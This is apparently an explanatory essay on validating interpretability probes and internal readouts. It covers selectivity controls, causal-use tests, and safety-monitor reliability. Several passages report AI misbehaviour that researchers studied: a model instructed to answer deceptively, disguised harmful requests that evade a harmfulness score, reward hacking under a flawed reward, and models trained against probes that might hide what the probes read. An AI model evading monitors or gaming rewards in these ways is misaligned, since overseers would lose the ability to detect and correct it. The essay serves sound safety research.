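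Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 92% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points, so its 92% is weak evidence about the model. The table gives some of Hewitt and Liang's results.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
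| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network learns random labels almost as well. Selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

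Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing, and the control is itself flawed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The control assumes that activations contain nothing that helps predict the random labels, but they usually contain the word's identity, which does help.

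A better control targets the particular shortcut a probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers transplanted activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trained probes to predict which transplants would work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

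An untrained network is another useful comparison, which Lam-Muir used when looking for unspoken answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### Presence and use

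Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information the probe finds. For example, the earlier model that tells cows from camels by shape gives the ground a weight of zero. A probe on its inputs could identify the ground perfectly, but changing the ground would never change the model's answer.

To test for use, researchers change the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. If a linear probe has weights **w**, they can remove what it reads by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along **w**:

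$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

The harmfulness probe in the earlier example had **w** = (−2, 2). Removing the component along **w** turns both the harmful request's activations, (1, 2), and the harmless request's, (2, 1), into (1.5, 1.5), so the probe can no longer distinguish them. If the model still refuses one and answers the other, it must be using something else. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) ran tests of this kind on BERT and found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model needed that property for its task.

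In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied tiny models that complete strings of nested brackets. A probe's estimates of how deeply nested each position was had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the directions that the probe used didn't lower the models' accuracy. But blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its opening partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

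Other interventions in the same study suggested that the models do use depth to direct attention. If removing information changes nothing, that is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use it, because the model may use the information elsewhere or keep another copy.

In larger models, a probe can combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each one matched the probe, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

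Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which explains some of this difference. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the shared features mostly turned "True" into "False", whether or not the statement was true, so it didn't make the model more honest.

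Interventions can also reveal that a model underuses a signal. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) found that speech-processing models represented more about a speaker's tone of voice than the models' answers expressed. Strengthening that signal changed the probabilities of the answers, so the signal did influence them. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), by contrast, replacing a readable component of emotional information changed at most about 2% more answers. Probes alone wouldn't have distinguished these cases.

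### Recognizing harm and predicting compliance

An internal measurement can capture one property well and still predict another poorly. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal scores for harmful intent predict which harmful requests a model will answer. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, wrote a plain and a disguised version of each, and had Llama 3.1 8B respond to all of them. They computed each score from the model's attention before it began to respond.

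On the plain requests, the score separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of 0.936. Disguising the requests lowered this to 0.803, so they looked safer by this score even though the number of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5 to 27.

Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the score had an AUROC of only 0.220 for predicting which ones would get a harmful answer. This means that when a request that got a harmful answer was paired with one that didn't, the one that didn't had the higher danger score 78% of the time. A plausible reason is that the model tends to refuse requests when it detects the harm in them, so the requests that succeed are mostly ones whose harm it represents weakly, and those get low scores. Luo and colleagues treat the cause as unsettled.

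The reversal matters to anyone who uses the score as a filter. At a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless requests, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 harmful requests that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. This still reduced harmful answers from 27 to 23, but among the harmful requests that got through, the share that succeeded rose from 27% to 35%.

The activations contained the missing information. Luo and colleagues trained a new readout on the same internal features, but with the model's actual responses as labels, and it predicted harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.930.

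The reversal held with a second automated judge, which counted only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful. The original score's AUROC was again 0.220. However, no humans checked the labels in a blinded audit, and the result varied more across models. With each model's own score, the AUROC was 0.078 for Qwen, which gave only ten harmful answers, and 0.470 for Mistral, close to chance. Mistral had already complied with 68% of the plain requests, so disguising them made little difference.

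Luo and colleagues distinguish three claims about such a score: that it measures the property it learned, that it predicts an outcome, and that a chosen threshold will keep working. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For example, the harmfulness score's AUROC fell from 0.985 on familiar kinds of requests to 0.850 on a different collection, which is still fairly good. But its F1 score at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559.

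### Confident failures

Luo and colleagues also cite *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which found that safety classifiers can fall to chance while remaining confident. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize toxic comments from the activations of two Qwen models, then changed the activations to imitate a model update. The AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

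Confidence stays high because it depends on an example's distance from the classifier's boundary, on either side. A raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that a comment is toxic. If a disturbance lowers the score to −2, the classifier is 88% confident that the comment is harmless. An operator who monitored only average confidence would see little sign of the error.

The experiment used simulated updates, however, and they probably disturbed the activations much more than the paper suggests. The paper equates noise of 0.02 with turning the activations by about one degree, but its formula for random noise adds that amount to each of 896 dimensions. The noise then has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns activations of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The experiment is good evidence that confidence can hide a failure, but it is weak evidence that ordinary updates cause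 such failures.

A probe can also fail on new data without any change to the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe for truth in a task about comparing numbers. In all of its training data, the correct answer was the larger number, so the probe could succeed by detecting which number was larger. It scored 1.000 under that rule, but 0.000 in some layers when the researchers reversed the rule. A new probe trained under the reversed rule scored 1.000 in those layers, so the model still represented the truth.

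### A diagnostic that shared features with the reward

Training can spoil a measurement even if nobody trains on it directly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward that scored citations, legal jargon and length but ignored correctness. They also tracked a diagnostic from 0 to 1 meant to expose answers that only looked lawyerly. It used the same three features and depended almost entirely on length.

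Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50% to 7%, while the diagnostic's average rose from 0.84 to 0.98. On a set of 84 questions, the diagnostic settled near 0.99 for almost every response, and nearly all the responses were wrong. Someone could have taken the rise as a sign that the model was changing. But once every response scored about the same, the diagnostic couldn't separate good responses from bad ones.

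Most of the responses marked wrong contained no answer. The share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and the researchers suspect that long responses hit the 256-token limit before the final line. About two-thirds of the roughly 35 responses that gave an answer were right. The experiment was also a single training run, so it is better evidence about the diagnostic than about the model's legal reasoning.

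This diagnostic used only the text, but a measurement of activations could fail in the same way. Suppose a probe for careful reasoning partly responds to answer length. If developers reward longer ones, the probe's score will rise even if the reasoning doesn't improve and nobody has used the probe in training.

### Training on a readout

Training a model directly on an internal readout can also make the readout's score misleading. The score may improve because the model has learned to behave better, or because it has learned to represent the same behavior in a way the readout no longer detects.

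*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both outcomes. The researchers penalized models whenever a probe detected harmfulness or dishonesty in their activations. When they kept the harmfulness probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models continued to give harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment, training with updated probes raised Qwen3 14B's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

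The signal also survived in the finished models, where linear probes trained from scratch had an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before. But the main comparison used the same kind of labeled text that the original probes were trained on, so it doesn't show whether a probe would detect a model hiding its own dishonesty. The models trained against harmfulness probes also rarely refused outright. Some changed the subject, and many responses were disrupted text.

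In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda (2026) worried more about updated probes than fixed ones. After training a model against a fixed probe, a developer can probably train a new probe, but repeated updating might eventually produce a model that no simple probe can read. The later result counts against that worry for the models and amounts of training it covered, but stronger training could still have this effect. Nanda supports more research on the question. Some of his critics want developers to use internal readouts only for checking finished models, much as they would keep a private set of test questions.

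Taking the readings from a frozen copy of the original model is a partial safeguard. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce false statements by Gemma 3 12B. The model in training couldn't get a higher reward by changing its own activations, though it could still write text that produced wrong readings in the frozen copy. The full system reduced false statements by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the model making fewer of them by itself, and the rest came from corrections made while the system was running.

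A probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) points out that an accurate probe is useless if it gives nearly the same reward to everything the current model produces. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

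### Five tests for a readout

These failures suggest several tests for a readout before anyone relies on it. It should predict an outcome it wasn't fitted to, work on new data, and add information beyond accuracy or another measure of outputs. If researchers change the internal state it measures, the model's behavior should change as predicted. Developers should also keep the readout out of training and check that it doesn't share features with the reward.

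Luo and colleagues' harmfulness score is a good probe to test in this way. For a geometric measure, take centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

*A* and *B* are tables of activations with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ with a subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

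CKA can hide a change, much as accuracy can. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, and an update keeps one and replaces the other with unrelated values with the same variance. If the two dimensions have equal variance, CKA falls to 0.5. If the unchanged dimension has 100 times the variance of the other, CKA stays at 0.9999, even if the model's answers depend entirely on the dimension that changed.

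In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare GPT-2's activations on ordinary text with its activations on damaged versions of that text. They removed the five dimensions with the most variance so that these would not dominate the score. CKA was lowest when they replaced or mistyped characters, which also changed the model's generated text the most. But with 30% of the text damaged, replacing whole tokens raised the model's loss more than either kind of character damage. The low CKA for damaged characters is also hard to interpret, because changing characters changes how the text divides into tokens, and the two sets of activations then no longer match token for token.

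| Test | Harmfulness score | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts an outcome it wasn't fitted to | Ranks compliance backwards on Llama | Roughly tracks changes in generated text, but not loss |
| Adds to measures of outputs | Yes, but with the sign reversed | Differs from them, but with no demonstrated gain in prediction |
| Holds on new data | Ranking mostly holds, threshold doesn't | Not compared across models |
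| Survives intervention | Causal pathway unknown | Can change without a meaningful change in function |
| Kept out of training | Yes | Yes |

The entry about the reversed sign comes from a statistical model that also included whether Llama had complied with the plain version of each request. The harmfulness score still helped predict compliance with the disguised version, but a higher score meant compliance was *less* likely. An operator who knew this could use the score, but someone who read it as a measure of danger would draw the wrong conclusion.

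The readout that Luo and colleagues trained on actual responses is more promising. On a separate collection of requests, its AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for the best method that used only the words of the request. The activations therefore added some information beyond those words, but much less than the original experiment's AUROC of 0.930 suggests.
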